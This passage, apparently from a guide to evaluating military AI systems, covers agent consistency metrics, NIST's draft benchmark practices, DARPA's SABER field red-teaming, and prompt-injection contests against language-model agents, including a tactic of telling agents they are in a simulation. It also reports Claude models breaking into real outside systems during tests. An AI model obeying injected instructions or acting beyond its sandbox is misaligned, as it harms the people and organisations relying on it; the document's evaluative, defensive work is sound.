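The worst score also needs careful interpretation, because the lowest of many scores is partly due to bad luck. Suppose a detector's true detection rate is 80 percent for each of the ministry's 17 factor values, and the evaluators test each value on 100 vehicles. If the 17 scores varied independently, the lowest would average about 73 percent, below the floor of 75. The exact figure would differ in practice because each image has both a terrain and a kind of light, so the same vehicle counts toward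 more than one score. Evaluators can make each interval about 50 percent wider to allow for 17 comparisons, but it is better to test the worst condition again on new images. If the detector scores 73 percent at twilight the first time and 81 the second, the low first score was likely due to chance, but if the second score is 72, the ministry has found a weakness.

### Consistency between runs

A language model that carries out office tasks may complete a task once and fail at it the next time, and its average success rate doesn't show this. Suppose two agents each complete an average of 60 out of 100 supply requests. Agent A completes the same 60 every time, so staff can learn which requests to handle themselves. Agent B completes each request on three attempts out of five, so staff have to check them all.

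Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, measure the difference with a score for outcome consistency:

> outcome consistency = average over all tasks of (2p − 1)²

Here p is the share of runs in which the agent completed the task. Agent A scores 1 and agent B scores 0.04. An agent that fails every task on every run also scores 1, so the score means little without the agent's accuracy. Small numbers of runs also inflate the scores of inconsistent agents. An agent with an even chance of success on every run should score 0, but with five runs per task it would average 0.2.

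Rabanser and colleagues ran 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, five times on each task. They used 165 research tasks from GAIA, a test for general assistants, and 26 of the 50 airline customer-service tasks in the original τ-bench. The researchers left out the other 24 because an earlier study had found errors in them. Outcome consistency was low for all the models, and smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. Across 24 months of releases, overall reliability improved moderately on τ-bench and hardly at all on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both.

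These results justify measuring consistency, but they are weaker evidence about any particular product. The researchers tried only one agent design on each test, and developers have since released more capable models. To isolate other causes of variation, the researchers also turned off the deliberate randomness in the models' answers where the settings allowed it, so agents may be less consistent in ordinary use. Miller advises against changing this setting to reduce noise, because doing so changes the system being tested and can increase the variation between questions. A ministry should run its tests with the settings it will use in service.

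The study's measure of overall reliability combines consistency with two other properties. One is robustness, which the researchers calculate as accuracy under changed conditions divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1. Most models performed well when the researchers made tools fail or changed data formats, but some did much worse when given the same instruction in different words. The ratio alone can mislead a buyer. An agent whose accuracy drops from 40 to 38 percent scores 0.95, while one whose accuracy drops from 90 to 81 percent scores 0.90 but is still more than twice as accurate.

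The other property is predictability, or how well an agent's stated confidence predicts its success. An agent that completes 80 percent of tasks and reports 80 percent confidence every time is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence doesn't help staff decide which tasks to check. Newer models were better calibrated, but on GAIA they were not noticeably better at distinguishing their successes from their failures.

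Rabanser and colleagues keep safety out of the overall average because an agent that behaves well 99 percent of the time and causes a catastrophe in the other 1 percent would still have a high mean. They also argue that greater capability does not guarantee reliability unless a model never fails, since two equally accurate models can fail in very different ways. An agent with a 70 percent chance of success on each run has only a 17 percent chance of succeeding five times in a row (0.7⁵ ≈ 0.17). Attackers also benefit from this inconsistency because they can try repeatedly.

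### NIST's draft practices

In January 2026, NIST released a draft of AI 800-2, its guidance on automated benchmark tests of language models and agents. NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Automated Benchmark Evaluations* describes the draft's practices as preliminary and voluntary. NIST wrote them mainly for technical staff who run evaluations, but also for procurement specialists who read the results. The draft does not cover image detectors, though most of its advice on statistics would apply to them too.

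Princeton University's *Comment on NIST AI 800-2 Initial Public Draft* (2026), which Rabanser's group sent in March, supports the draft's structure but recommends addressing reliability throughout. By then the group had tested 14 models in more than 500 benchmark runs, using 12 measures.

| Stage | Practices in the draft | Princeton's additions |
|---|---|---|
| Objectives and benchmarks | Define the objective, then choose benchmarks that meet it; for high-stakes risks, consider worst-case behaviour | Make reliability an objective, and choose benchmarks that allow repeated runs and changed conditions |
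| Running the test | Design a protocol that allows fair comparisons, document its settings, track the results and look for bugs | Run every task several times, reword instructions, make tools fail and record the agent's confidence |
| Analysis and reporting | Quantify uncertainty, consider publishing results for each item and qualify claims | Report variation between runs on each task, the worst outcomes and how severe the failures were |

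The main disagreement is over how many times to run each item. According to the Princeton researchers, the draft treats this mostly as a trade-off between cost and uncertainty. That is sensible if the evaluators want only an average, since Miller's formula shows that extra runs soon stop helping and the money is better spent on more questions. But adding questions doesn't show whether an agent will repeat its success on the same question. A ministry that plans to let an agent act without supervision therefore needs repeated runs, even when they hardly change the agent's average.

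The researchers also want claims to include how people will use the system. An agent with 90 percent accuracy may be good enough if a clerk approves each action, but not if its actions take effect immediately. This matters for procurement because a supplier could test an agent as an assistant and then sell it as a replacement for the clerk.

NIST closed comments on the draft of AI 800-2 on 31 March 2026 and does not appear to have published a final version. In November it opened comments on a separate draft, *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), about measuring how much AI improves what people can do. *Best Practice*, a guide from the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, builds on AI 800-2 and still links to the initial draft. The network's ten members include Britain and the United States. The guide advises evaluators to check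 whether a benchmark has enough items to detect the differences they care about, and to compare automatic grading with human judgement on a representative sample. It does not cover how to interpret results, so an evaluator who follows it must still decide how wide an interval, or how poor a result in the worst condition, the buyer can accept.

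## Red-teaming vehicles and drones in the field

In the field, a model is one part of a vehicle or drone that also has sensors, radio links, other software and a human supervisor. A high score on stored images therefore does not show whether an opponent could stop a mission by interfering with one of these parts. To find out, evaluators have to attack the complete system in realistic conditions. DARPA has published a detailed plan for such exercises in its SABER programme, which it announced on 29 January 2025, according to Sherman's *DARPA aims to develop new framework for operational testing of AI-enabled systems* (2025).

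### Why laboratory attacks may not carry over

DARPA started SABER because nobody had practically demonstrated attacks on AI in operational settings, according to its programme summary. The programme's solicitation, *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), points out that laboratory studies usually skip getting access to the system and delivering the attack through a real sensor in changing conditions.

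Each extra step an attack requires lowers its chance of success. Suppose an attacker has a 50 percent chance of reaching the right part of the system, then a 60 percent chance of delivering the attack intact, then an 80 percent chance of making the model err, which is the only one of these figures a laboratory test would measure. If half of those errors affect the mission, the attack succeeds 12 percent of the time (0.5 × 0.6 × 0.8 × 0.5).

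DARPA treats laboratory results as an upper bound on what attacks can achieve in practice. That assumption is reasonable for a single attempt using one method, and it fits the APRICOT results, where patches did much worse in photographs than in digital images. It is less safe for a whole system, because an opponent can try again or combine methods. Ten independent attempts with a 12 percent chance each would succeed at least once about 72 percent of the time. In Bastian's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2025), the slides for prospective contractors, the programme manager says that no previous work has combined physical, cyber and electronic attacks with attacks on the AI itself. Laboratory studies could therefore understate the danger from several attacks together, even if they overstate the effect of each one.

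Bastian's slides show that the Pentagon already has a six-phase routine for testing cybersecurity. The last two phases are a cooperative assessment, in which testers work with the system's owners, and an adversarial assessment, in which they act as the enemy. The equivalent routine for AI stops after three early phases and has no red-teaming. The slides also list what an AI red team would lack if the Pentagon set one up: suitable tools, tactics, a test range, and rules for certifying the team.

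### The teams and the rules

SABER has three groups of participants. Contractors develop attack techniques, and one contractor combines them into a shared toolkit. Blue teams provide vehicles and drones they have already developed. A government team, which may include national laboratories and university research centres, plans the exercises, carries out the attacks with the contractors' tools and measures the effects. The contractors and the government team form the red team.

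The government team therefore helps to judge its own work. DARPA acknowledges that the programme's score measures this team's performance more directly than the contractors'. SABER could separate the two roles by having people outside the red team record the vehicle's speed and the cost of each attack. GARD made a similar separation between defences and their testbed.

The red team starts without passwords, model weights (the numbers a model learns in training) or hidden ways into the system, so it has to gain access as part of the attack. DARPA plans to vary how much information the team gets, which could distort the score. If DARPA hands over information that an opponent would need six months to steal, the attack will look six months faster than it would be for that opponent. Evaluators should therefore report results separately for each level of information the team receives.

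SABER's red team may interfere with the surroundings, the sensors, the data, the process that trains and delivers the model, or the model in use. But the attack has to work through the AI, so taking over a vehicle's steering directly is out of scope, even if it would be easier. This rule keeps the exercise focused on weaknesses that ordinary cybersecurity testing may miss. A real opponent would not follow it, so a vehicle that does well in SABER could still be easy to stop by other means.

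DARPA told bidders that the red team will not confer with the blue teams during experiments. The blue teams will get feedback, but making their systems more robust is outside the programme's scope. A buyer who wants to know whether a fix worked would need another exercise.

### The four stages

DARPA planned SABER as a single 24-month programme:

| Stage | Months | Work |
|---|---|---|
| Preparation | 1–4 | Develop the first tools and plan the exercises |
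| Ground-vehicle exercise | 5–13 | Experiments in months 5, 7, 10 and 13 |
| Drone exercise | 14–22 | Experiments in months 14, 16, 19 and 22 |
| Wrap-up | 23–24 | Finish the toolkit and write up the tactics and lessons |

Each exercise has four experiments, each lasting about a week. In the first, the red team uses only existing tools, which gives a baseline. In the other three, it also uses the contractors' tools.

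Dstl's five-day field trial at Portland Harbour collected data for AI instead of attacking it. The SABER red team returns to the same kind of system over nine months, so it can find out why an attack failed, change the attack and try again. A determined opponent would do the same, and a single five-day event leaves little time for this.

Repeated visits also make the results harder to interpret. SABER's hypothesis is that a red team with the latest tools can assess a system more effectively than a team without them. But by month 13 the red team will know the vehicle much better than it did in month 5, so it might have improved even with its old tools. DARPA could separate the effect of the new tools from the effect of practice by giving a second team the same practice but none of the new tools, but the published plan does not include such a team.

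### A ground vehicle and a drone

In the first exercise, a vehicle drives itself across rough terrain to a goal, and the red team tries to reduce its average speed. The vehicle probably comes from RACER, DARPA's programme on off-road driving. A prospective contractor asked about RACER's cameras and laser sensors, and DARPA answered without correcting the assumption that the exercise would use a RACER vehicle.

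DARPA's *RACER's finish line* (2026) describes software that can drive any suitably equipped vehicle off-road without GPS or a mapped route. In November 2025, soldiers playing the enemy in a mock battle in California sent RACER vehicles on long-range reconnaissance. One sergeant called RACER "a great system". This is useful evidence about whether soldiers want the vehicles, but the article gives no performance figures and mentions no attack on the AI.

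RACER's developers can retrain a model for new terrain in about a day, which used to take weeks. This helps a force that moves somewhere unfamiliar, but the model may differ from one experiment to the next. Evaluators need to record the model version for every run, or they could attribute to the red team a change that came from retraining. SABER also covers the retraining process, since an attacker might tamper with the new data. DARPA does not guarantee that a blue team will train on data the red team has altered.

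The second exercise uses drones that fly reconnaissance or strike missions. Their AI is meant to let them carry on when jamming cuts the link to the operator. The red team tries to make more of these missions fail.

Bastian chose two unlike systems so that tactics developed on them should apply to others:

| Characteristic | Ground vehicle | Drone |
|---|---|---|
| View | From the ground | From the air |
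| Light | Natural light and its own | Natural light only |
| Sensors | Several, including cameras, laser, radar and GPS | Camera, with thermal imaging optional |
| Movement | In two dimensions, constrained by terrain | In three dimensions |
| Approach | Along predictable paths | From any direction |

An attack that works on both systems would probably be worth trying on a third. But the two systems differ in every row of the table, so if an attack slows the vehicle and has no effect on the drone, nobody can tell which difference was responsible. By the measure used earlier for datasets, the two systems cover all ten values in the table but only 20 of the 40 pairs of values. Some of the missing pairs make little sense, such as a view from the air with movement in two dimensions. Others are realistic, such as a ground robot with only a camera, and would need their own tests.

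### The effectiveness score

DARPA judges the red team by a score that combines damage, time and cost:

> R = 1 / (θP × P + θT × T + θC × C)

P is the system's performance under attack divided by its normal performance. If a vehicle normally averages 20 km/h and the attack slows it to 12, P is 0.6. T and C are the time and cost, including computing, of preparing and delivering the attack, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1. The three θs are weights that add up to one. A more damaging, faster or cheaper attack makes the denominator smaller and R larger.

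With equal weights, P = 0.6, T = 0.5 and C = 0.4 give an R of 2.0. DARPA wants R to exceed the baseline by 10 percent in the second experiment, 20 percent in the third and 40 percent in the fourth. With a baseline of 2.0, the goal for the fourth experiment would be 2.8.

The red team could reach the same score of 2.8 in very different ways. If time and cost stayed the same, it would have to slow the vehicle to 17 percent of its normal speed instead of 60 percent. Or it could do the same damage as before and cut time and cost from a total of 0.9 to 0.47. A commander would worry much more about the first result.

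The weights can also reverse the order of two attacks:

| Attack | P | T | C | R with equal weights | R with 80% of the weight on P |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Slows the vehicle slightly, quick and cheap | 0.9 | 0.1 | 0.1 | 2.73 | 1.35 |
| Almost stops the vehicle, slow and expensive | 0.1 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 2.00 | 4.55 |
| No attack at all | 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 3.00 | 1.25 |

With equal weights, a red team that did nothing would beat both attacks and the 2.8 goal. DARPA would hardly count that as a success, but a trivial attack that uses almost no resources would score nearly as well. Evaluators can keep such attacks from scoring well by requiring a minimum amount of damage before they calculate R, or by putting most of the weight on P. DARPA has not published its weights and says they may differ between the two exercises.

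R also depends on the scales for time and cost, which DARPA will decide how to set after each baseline experiment. If the top of the cost scale is $100,000, a $40,000 attack has a C of 0.4. If the top is $1 million, C falls to 0.04 and R rises from 2.0 to 2.6. Scores from the ground and drone exercises therefore can't be compared unless their scales and weights match. It would be most useful for DARPA to publish P, T and C separately, in kilometres per hour, days and dollars.

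The formula leaves out some important effects. DARPA plans to experiment with how easy attacks are to notice, but R does not take this into account. A supervisor who spots an attack can stop the vehicle or send another, while a hidden attack could work for weeks. Average speed is also a crude measure of harm. An attack that makes the vehicle slow down for an imaginary obstacle reduces P, but one that makes it drive at full speed towards a real ditch may not reduce P until the vehicle crashes.

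### Which direction means more risk

Bastian's slides describe 1/R as "a proxy measure for operational security risk", but it makes more sense to read it as a measure of how well the system resists attack, with a low value meaning more risk. When the red team in the example improves R from 2.0 to 2.8, 1/R falls from 0.50 to 0.36. Taken literally, the slides' description would mean that risk fell as the attacks got better.

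R can also rise without the vehicle becoming more vulnerable. If the blue team has changed nothing, the red team has only learned more about what an opponent could do. For the same reason, the best attack found in the exercise is more relevant to a buyer than the average. R leaves out how likely an opponent is to attack and how much harm a failure would do, and any estimate of risk needs both. A late supply truck and a strike on the wrong building, for example, could have the same P.

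The slides cause a further problem in the drone exercise. They define P as N divided by B, where B is the blue system's performance without an attack and N its performance with one. For drones, however, they list B as the mission success rate and N as the mission *failure* rate. Suppose the drones normally complete 80 percent of their missions, and that T is 0.5, C is 0.4 and the weights are equal:

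| Missions completed under attack | P from success rates | R | P with the failure rate as N | R |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | 0.50 | 2.14 | 0.75 | 1.82 |
| 20% | 0.25 | 2.61 | 1.00 | 1.58 |
| 0% | 0 | 3.33 | 1.25 | 1.40 |

If N is the failure rate, the red team's score gets worse as its attacks get better, and P can exceed 1. The solicitation avoids both problems by comparing the same measure of performance with and without the attack and limiting P to between zero and one. The failure rate on the slide probably just describes what the red team wants to increase. DARPA should use the success rate in both places when it calculates the drone scores.

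### Telling an attack from a bad day

P requires a measurement of normal performance under the same conditions as the attack. Bastian plans to test the ground vehicle in increasingly difficult surroundings. If the evaluators measured its normal speed on a dry track in June and attacked it in mud in November, they would attribute the mud's effect to the attack. They can avoid this by running the vehicle with and without the attack on the same course on the same day, in random order. The supervisor should not know which runs include an attack, because a worried supervisor might intervene more often.

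The number of runs is a harder problem. Suppose the drones complete 8 of 10 normal missions and 5 of 10 under attack. The attack seems to cut the success rate by 30 percentage points, but the margin of error is about 40 points, so the attack may have had no effect. The scores are just as uncertain. To raise R from 2.0 to 2.2, the first of DARPA's goals, the red team would have to reduce P from 0.6 to 0.46 with time and cost unchanged. With ten missions of each kind, chance alone typically moves P by about 0.2. A hundred of each would reduce this to about 0.07, but that is a lot to fly in one week. The ground exercise can probably manage with fewer runs, since it measures speed, which gives more information than a pass or fail. DARPA has not said how many runs it plans for either exercise.

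The ministry would face the same limits with its own drone. Its written claim covers only the detector, so it would first need a claim about the whole drone, for example that crews find a hidden convoy on at least 70 percent of flights while someone tries to prevent it. It should then give its red team the people, time and money that the threat model allows. To limit flight costs, the ministry could use the computer tests to choose the two or three most damaging patterns and test only those on the range. Each would need matching flights over vehicles with plain panels. The ministry should also let the red team try at least one idea of its own, because a field exercise that only repeats the computer tests would miss whatever those tests left out.

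### Awards and results so far

DARPA had told bidders to expect a start in early November 2025, but the two contracts with published start or award dates are from 1 February 2026. HigherGov's *HR001126CE029* (2026) lists one for Lockheed Martin, worth up to $4,699,075 and running to 31 January 2028, and reports 51 bids. SAM Daily's *Securing Artificial Intelligence for Battlefield Effective Robustness (SABER)* (2026) lists an award of $3,888,370 to BAE Systems. According to the notice, DARPA will reimburse the company's costs instead of fixing a price because there is little or no past experience on which to base an estimate. In May, the software company Kitware (2026) announced a two-year, $4 million contract. It leads work on physical attacks and will take part in the field tests.

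These three contracts total about $12.6 million, and there may be others. None of the announcements names the contractor that will build the shared toolkit. Some also make the programme sound more protective than it is. Military & Aerospace Electronics' *Lockheed Martin, BAE to defend military artificial intelligence (AI) from data poisoning* describes the companies as defending AI, but DARPA told bidders that SABER was interested in assessing vulnerabilities and "not interested in defense".

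If February 2026 was month one, the ground-vehicle experiments fall in June, August and November 2026 and February 2027, and the drone exercise runs from March to November 2027. The first three experiments should have taken place by early December 2026. No results, including baseline scores, are public, and DARPA has not confirmed that the experiments happened on schedule.

So far, outsiders have a detailed plan for testing whether laboratory attacks work in the field, but no published results from SABER. The lack of results is weak evidence either way, because participants in the exercises need at least a secret clearance and contractors need DARPA's approval before they publish anything. The Pentagon's operational test office and US Cyber Command are among the organisations DARPA expects to take over the methods, so they may see detailed results that suppliers and allied governments never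 do.

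## Red-teaming language models and reusing the attacks as a test set

A red team can attack a language model without a test range, vehicles or good weather. Its members type an attack, read the response within seconds and try again, so one exercise can produce hundreds of thousands of attempts. Evaluators can save the text of each successful attack and run it against other models as a benchmark. But the benchmark scores depend on who took part in the exercise and which models they attacked, and the attacks become outdated quickly.

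Suppose the ministry wants an AI agent to handle supply requests. The agent reads emails from army units and contractors, checks the stock and places orders. An attacker might send an invoice with hidden instructions, and the agent might follow them as if they came from the ministry. This is called indirect prompt injection, or agent hijacking.

### From an attack to a test item

The evaluators need to define a violation before testing starts. If the rule is that the agent "must not behave badly", testers can claim almost any odd answer as a success. A better rule is that the agent must not place, change or cancel an order unless an authorised officer requested it, because evaluators can check this against a log of the agent's actions. They also need to decide whether an attack has to stay hidden to count as a success. If the agent places a false order but tells the clerk about strange instructions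 in an invoice, the clerk can still cancel the order. The ministry could count visible and hidden violations separately.

The ministry then has to choose testers. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* (Kennedy, Patlak and colleagues, 2025) describes an online exercise that the nonprofit Humane Intelligence ran with NIST in autumn 2024. Any adult living in the United States could enter, and 457 people enrolled. Humane Intelligence then picked testers from the 30 highest scorers for a three-day exercise on office software. Kennedy and colleagues, some of whom work for Humane Intelligence, argue that developers' own teams are often too similar to one another and rely on the developers' categories of harm. An open qualifier is a cheap way to find talented outsiders. But the qualifier included tasks such as making a meal planner give harmful advice, and skill at that may not carry over to attacking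 a supply agent. The ministry would also want supply officers on the team, because they know what a normal order looks like.

The test environment should contain a copy of the ordering system and invented records, with no connection to the real ones. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* reports that in 2026 Claude models broke into real outside systems in four incidents during tests, because a misconfiguration had connected a supposedly simulated environment to the internet. The ministry's evaluators should therefore try to reach an outside server from inside the environment before the first attack and after every change to the setup.

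Prizes influence what testers look for. If the ministry pays for every success, a tester who finds one working trick will probably reuse it. If it pays only for the first success in each scenario, testers have a reason to try the scenarios that nobody has broken yet. A ministry can combine the two, but if it wants a varied test set, it should spend most of the prize money on first successes.

Evaluators then have to judge whether each attack succeeded, and small error rates matter when real successes are rare. Suppose an automatic judge wrongly accepts 1 percent of failed attacks. If 30 of 1,000 attacks really succeed, the judge will also accept about 10 failures, so a quarter of the recorded successes will be false. If only 5 succeed, two-thirds will be false. Evaluators can reduce these errors by using ordinary software to check the log of actions and by having people review the rejections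 that testers dispute. People can also review a sample of accepted attacks, since testers have no reason to dispute mistakes in their favour.

The evaluators also have to remove duplicates. Searching for identical texts is easy, but it misses copies that differ by even one word. Grouping similar attacks and limiting how many from each group enter the test set works better.

To reuse an attack as a test item, evaluators should save its text along with the scenario, the place where the attacker's text goes, the tools the agent could use, the check for a violation and the version of the model that failed. They should also run the attack several times before saving it, because a single success may have been luck.

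### The Pentagon's military-medicine pilot

On 2 January 2025, the Pentagon announced that the CDAO and Humane Intelligence had finished a red-team pilot on language models in military medicine. More than 200 clinicians and healthcare analysts tested how well three popular models summarised clinical notes and gave medical advice as chatbots. They reported over 800 potential vulnerabilities and biases. DefenseScoop's *CDAO exposes ‘biases that could impact the military’s healthcare system’* adds that the participants were volunteers who wrote fictional cases instead of using patients' records. The organisers masked the models' names to prevent bias. A spokesperson said some findings concerned demographic bias, but gave few details.

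The 800 findings do not show how often the models failed, because the Pentagon did not report the number of attempts. If the participants made 2,000 attempts, 40 percent produced a finding, but if they made 40,000, only 2 percent did. The Pentagon also did not say how many findings were duplicates, how serious they were or how they were divided among the three models. Masking the models' names during the exercise was sensible, but keeping them secret afterwards prevents hospitals from using the comparison to choose a model.

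The pilot's more lasting product was supposed to be a set of benchmark datasets for evaluating future suppliers and tools. In *DoD to develop scalable genAI testing datasets*, Fox quotes the programme's lead, Matthew Johnson, calling the pilot a "pathfinder for generating a mass of testing data". Almost two years later, no such dataset appears to be public. *On the Military Applications of Large Language Models* (November 2025) still described the study behind the 800 findings as "yet-unpublished". The Pentagon may be using the data internally, and it has a good reason to hide test items from suppliers. It could still publish the number of items, the kinds of failure and the judging rules, much as NIST does for its hidden tests.

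*Red teaming ChatGPT in medicine to yield real-world insights on model behavior* (2025) describes a smaller civilian exercise in which 80 clinicians, students and technical professionals wrote 376 unique prompts. Each table had at least one computing expert and one clinician, and the organisers supplied clinical notes so that participants did not have to invent every case. Six medically trained reviewers then re-examined the answers. Because the organisers published the annotated dataset, other researchers can check whether they agree with the reviewers, but developers can also train on the prompts.

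### Known attacks and new ones

A model that resists every attack in an existing test may still fail against a new one. CAISI's *Strengthening AI Agent Hijacking Evaluations*, first published in January 2025, describes experiments on an agent that used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a model from October 2024. CAISI used AgentDojo, a public testing framework from ETH Zurich with four simulated settings: an office workspace, travel booking, a Slack messaging system and a bank. In each scenario, a user gives the agent an ordinary task, and the agent reads data that contain instructions for a harmful one. The attack succeeds if the agent completes the harmful task.

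The strongest attack already in AgentDojo succeeded 11 percent of the time. CAISI and red-teamers from Britain's AI Security Institute then developed new attacks on some of the workspace tasks and tested them on others they had held back. The best new attack succeeded 81 percent of the time. If the team had tested the attacks on the same tasks it used to develop them, the high success rate might only have reflected wording that suited those tasks. The new attacks also worked in the other three settings, so an attacker may not need to know much about the agent's job.

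As with the defences for image models, testing with known attacks poorly predicted what an adaptive attacker could do. This version of the model resisted the old attacks much better than the previous one, so a buyer who repeated only those attacks would have seen the improvement and missed the remaining weakness. The percentages are of little use for judging today's models.

An average can also hide the most damaging failures. CAISI separately compared attacks with five goals, from making an agent send a harmless email to a stranger to making it steal a user's largest files, delete the originals and demand a ransom. The attacks succeeded 57 percent of the time on average. They rarely stole files on a large scale, but often made the agent download and run a malicious program, which could let an attacker do almost anything else on the user's computer. The ministry should likewise report false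 orders separately from harmless errors, such as a wrongly worded reply.

### One attempt and a hundred

An attacker who can send one invoice can usually send many. If each attempt has a chance p of succeeding, and the attempts are independent, the chance of at least one success in n attempts is:

> 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ

With a 2 percent success rate, 100 attempts give an 87 percent chance of at least one success (1 − 0.98¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.87).

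| Success rate per attempt | Chance of success in 10 attempts | Chance of success in 100 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 5% | 39% |
| 2% | 18% | 87% |
| 8.5% | 59% | more than 99.9% |

When CAISI tried the attacks 25 times on each of its five harmful tasks, the average success rate rose from 57 to 80 percent. If every attempt in every scenario had had an independent 57 percent chance of success, the attacks would have worked at least once in practically all the scenarios. Instead, they apparently failed every time in some scenarios and succeeded easily in others.

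A ministry buying an AI agent needs to know whether its failures are spread across many kinds of request or concentrated in a few. Suppose an agent handles 100 kinds of request and attacks succeed 2 percent of the time on average. If every kind has a 2 percent chance of failing on each attempt, at least one of 100 attempts will succeed against about 87 of them. If two kinds always fail and the other 98 never do, the attacks will succeed against only those two, and the ministry can have its clerks handle them instead. Evaluators can distinguish these cases by repeating attacks on the same request and reporting the share of requests that fail within 1, 10 and 100 attempts.

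The ministry can also limit the number of attempts an attacker gets by monitoring for failed attacks. Suppose each attempt succeeds 2 percent of the time, and staff notice 5 percent of failed attempts and permanently block the attacker the first time they notice one. The chance of a success before the block is then at most about 29 percent (0.02 / (0.02 + 0.98 × 0.05)), however many invoices the attacker plans to send. This assumes that the attacker cannot return under another name, which the red team should also test because the benefit of monitoring depends on it.

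### Two public contests

Gray Swan AI, a company that runs red-team contests, and the UK AI Security Institute have helped produce two large collections of attacks on agents. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin and colleagues, 2025) reports on a challenge that ran from 8 March to 6 April 2025. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on a later three-week contest limited to indirect attacks.

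| | 2025 challenge | Injection contest |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | Almost 2,000 | 464 |
| Prize money | $171,800 | $40,000 |
| Models | 22 | 13 |
| Scenarios | 44 | 41 |
| Attempts | About 1.8 million | 271,588 |
| Successes | More than 62,000 | 8,648 |
| Attacks saved as a benchmark | 4,700 | 2,679 |

In the 2025 challenge, participants attacked anonymous agents that had simulated tools. One agent was a medical clerk that was not allowed to reveal another patient's records. Participants could give an agent instructions directly in the chat or hide them in data it would read. The organisers added new scenarios each week and gave prizes for the number of successes, for speed and for being first. An automatic judge assessed each attack, and participants could appeal to experts at the AI Security Institute.

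All 22 models that Zou and colleagues tested failed at least once in every scenario. Indirect attacks succeeded 27.1 percent of the time and direct ones 5.7 percent, so a supply agent that reads documents from strangers may be at more risk than a chatbot that only answers staff. The overall success rate was 12.7 percent, calculated from user sessions, and one session could probably contain several attempts. Calculated from attempts, the rate was 3.4 percent (62,000 successes in 1.8 million). Success rates like these are comparable only if they have the same denominator.

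The Agent Red Teaming benchmark consists of successful attacks from the challenge that passed a stricter automatic judge, with up to five for each pair of model and scenario. Nineteen models were tested on it, including two that had not been in the challenge. The models broke their rules in 20 to 60 percent of scenarios after a single attempt, and most did so in nearly all scenarios after ten attempts.

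The injection contest used a stricter definition of success. An attacker had to make the agent take a particular harmful action and, nearly always, keep the user from noticing. In most scenarios, ordinary software checked the agent's actions and a language model scored the agent's final message from 0 to 10. The organisers counted an attack as successful only if it passed both checks. They set the pass mark for the message from experience in earlier contests and did not test it on the new data.

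Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. These rates are shares of all attempts, including many that participants never submitted for judging, so any unsubmitted success counted as a failure. Participants submitted 67,634 attempts, and 12.8 percent of those succeeded.

Dziemian and colleagues describe their rates as an upper bound on how vulnerable the models are to a single message. This is reasonable in one respect, because participants could read the conversation and knew which action they had to cause, while a real attacker would have to guess. But the rates average over beginners and experts, so a skilled attacker could succeed more often. The organisers also asked suppliers to turn off the filters that some of them run alongside their models, so the results apply only to the models themselves. The ministry would need to test its agent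 with the filters it will use in service.

The ranking of models also calls for some caution, because several developers helped to design the scenarios, and Anthropic, whose model did best, proposed the contest. The organisers hid the models' names from participants, which made it hard for them to go easy on a favourite, but this would not remove any advantage a developer had from knowing what kinds of scenario to expect. Uneven effort probably does not explain the ranking, because similar numbers of people attacked most models, and attacks did not succeed at a higher rate on the models that more people attacked.

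Success was also concentrated in some scenarios. Participants made about 12,000 attempts against Claude Opus 4.5 in 37 scored scenarios, an average of 324 each. If every attempt had an independent 0.5 percent chance of success, participants should have broken about 30 scenarios, but they broke 13. The uneven spread of attempts explains some of the difference, but some scenarios were probably much harder than others.

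### Which attacks work on other models

Dziemian and colleagues ran their 2,679 saved attacks on all 13 contest models and two others to measure how well attacks transfer between models. The 44 attacks that had worked on Claude Opus 4.5 succeeded 44 to 81 percent of the time on each of the other models. None of the attacks that had worked on Qwen3 VL, one of the weaker models, succeeded on Opus.

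Attacks that beat robust models tend to work on other models too. One suggested explanation is that these attacks exploit a basic weakness in how models follow instructions, while weaker models also fall for simpler tricks. This is plausible, but participants could also adapt an attack that worked on one model for use on others, which would make attacks seem to transfer more easily. If the ministry's red team has little time, it could still begin with saved attacks that beat robust models, since those are the most likely to work on an unfamiliar one.

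The same pattern can make a saved test set too easy for a strong model. Participants found many more attacks on weak models, so those attacks make up most of the set. Dziemian and colleagues kept up to nine attacks for each pair of model and scenario, which yielded 344 from Gemini 2.5 Pro but only the 44 from Opus. Suppose a new model falls for 1 percent of attacks collected from weak models and 50 percent of those collected from strong ones. If the set has 950 attacks from weak models and 50 from strong ones, the overall attack success rate is about 3.5 percent. With 500 of each, it is 25.5 percent. Evaluators can avoid this by reporting a separate rate for each source model, just as the ministry reports separate scores for desert and farmland.

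The set also reflects the habits of a small number of people. The 50 most active participants accounted for about 88 percent of the activity in the contest. The organisers removed exact copies, but later found a family of 63 nearly identical attacks that worked in 21 scenarios and on nine models. All of them came from one person, who told the agent that it was in a simulation. A model that learned to resist this one tactic could improve its score without becoming much more robust to other attacks.

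Hard scenarios are also underrepresented, because a scenario that nobody broke on a given model adds no attacks from that model. Some attacks may have succeeded by luck, since the organisers judged each only once in the contest and many failed when repeated on the same model. The set contains only past successes, so failure rates on it are much higher than in the contest. Gemini 2.5 Pro failed in 8.5 percent of contest attempts but against 45 percent of the saved attacks. A supplier should therefore not compare its rate on a saved set with another model's contest rate.

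### Who gets the attacks, and why they go stale

Publishing an attack helps researchers but also gives it to criminals, so the organisers of the injection contest divided their data:

| Recipient | What they receive |
|---|---|
| The public | The testing software and 95 attacks that beat Qwen3 VL but no closed model |
| Developers that took part as partners | Attacks on their own models and on open-weight models |
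| The UK AI Security Institute and CAISI | The complete data |
| Other organisations | An evaluation on the full benchmark, on request |

The public attacks are of little use for checking a closed model. The organisers selected them because they had failed against every closed model in the transfer test, so those models would score almost perfectly. A ministry that buys a closed model should ask for an evaluation on the full set or work with one of the two government institutes. It is less clear whether the test cases from the 2025 challenge will be public. Zou and colleagues announce a public release in one passage, but in another they describe the benchmark as a private leaderboard that they will update after future contests.

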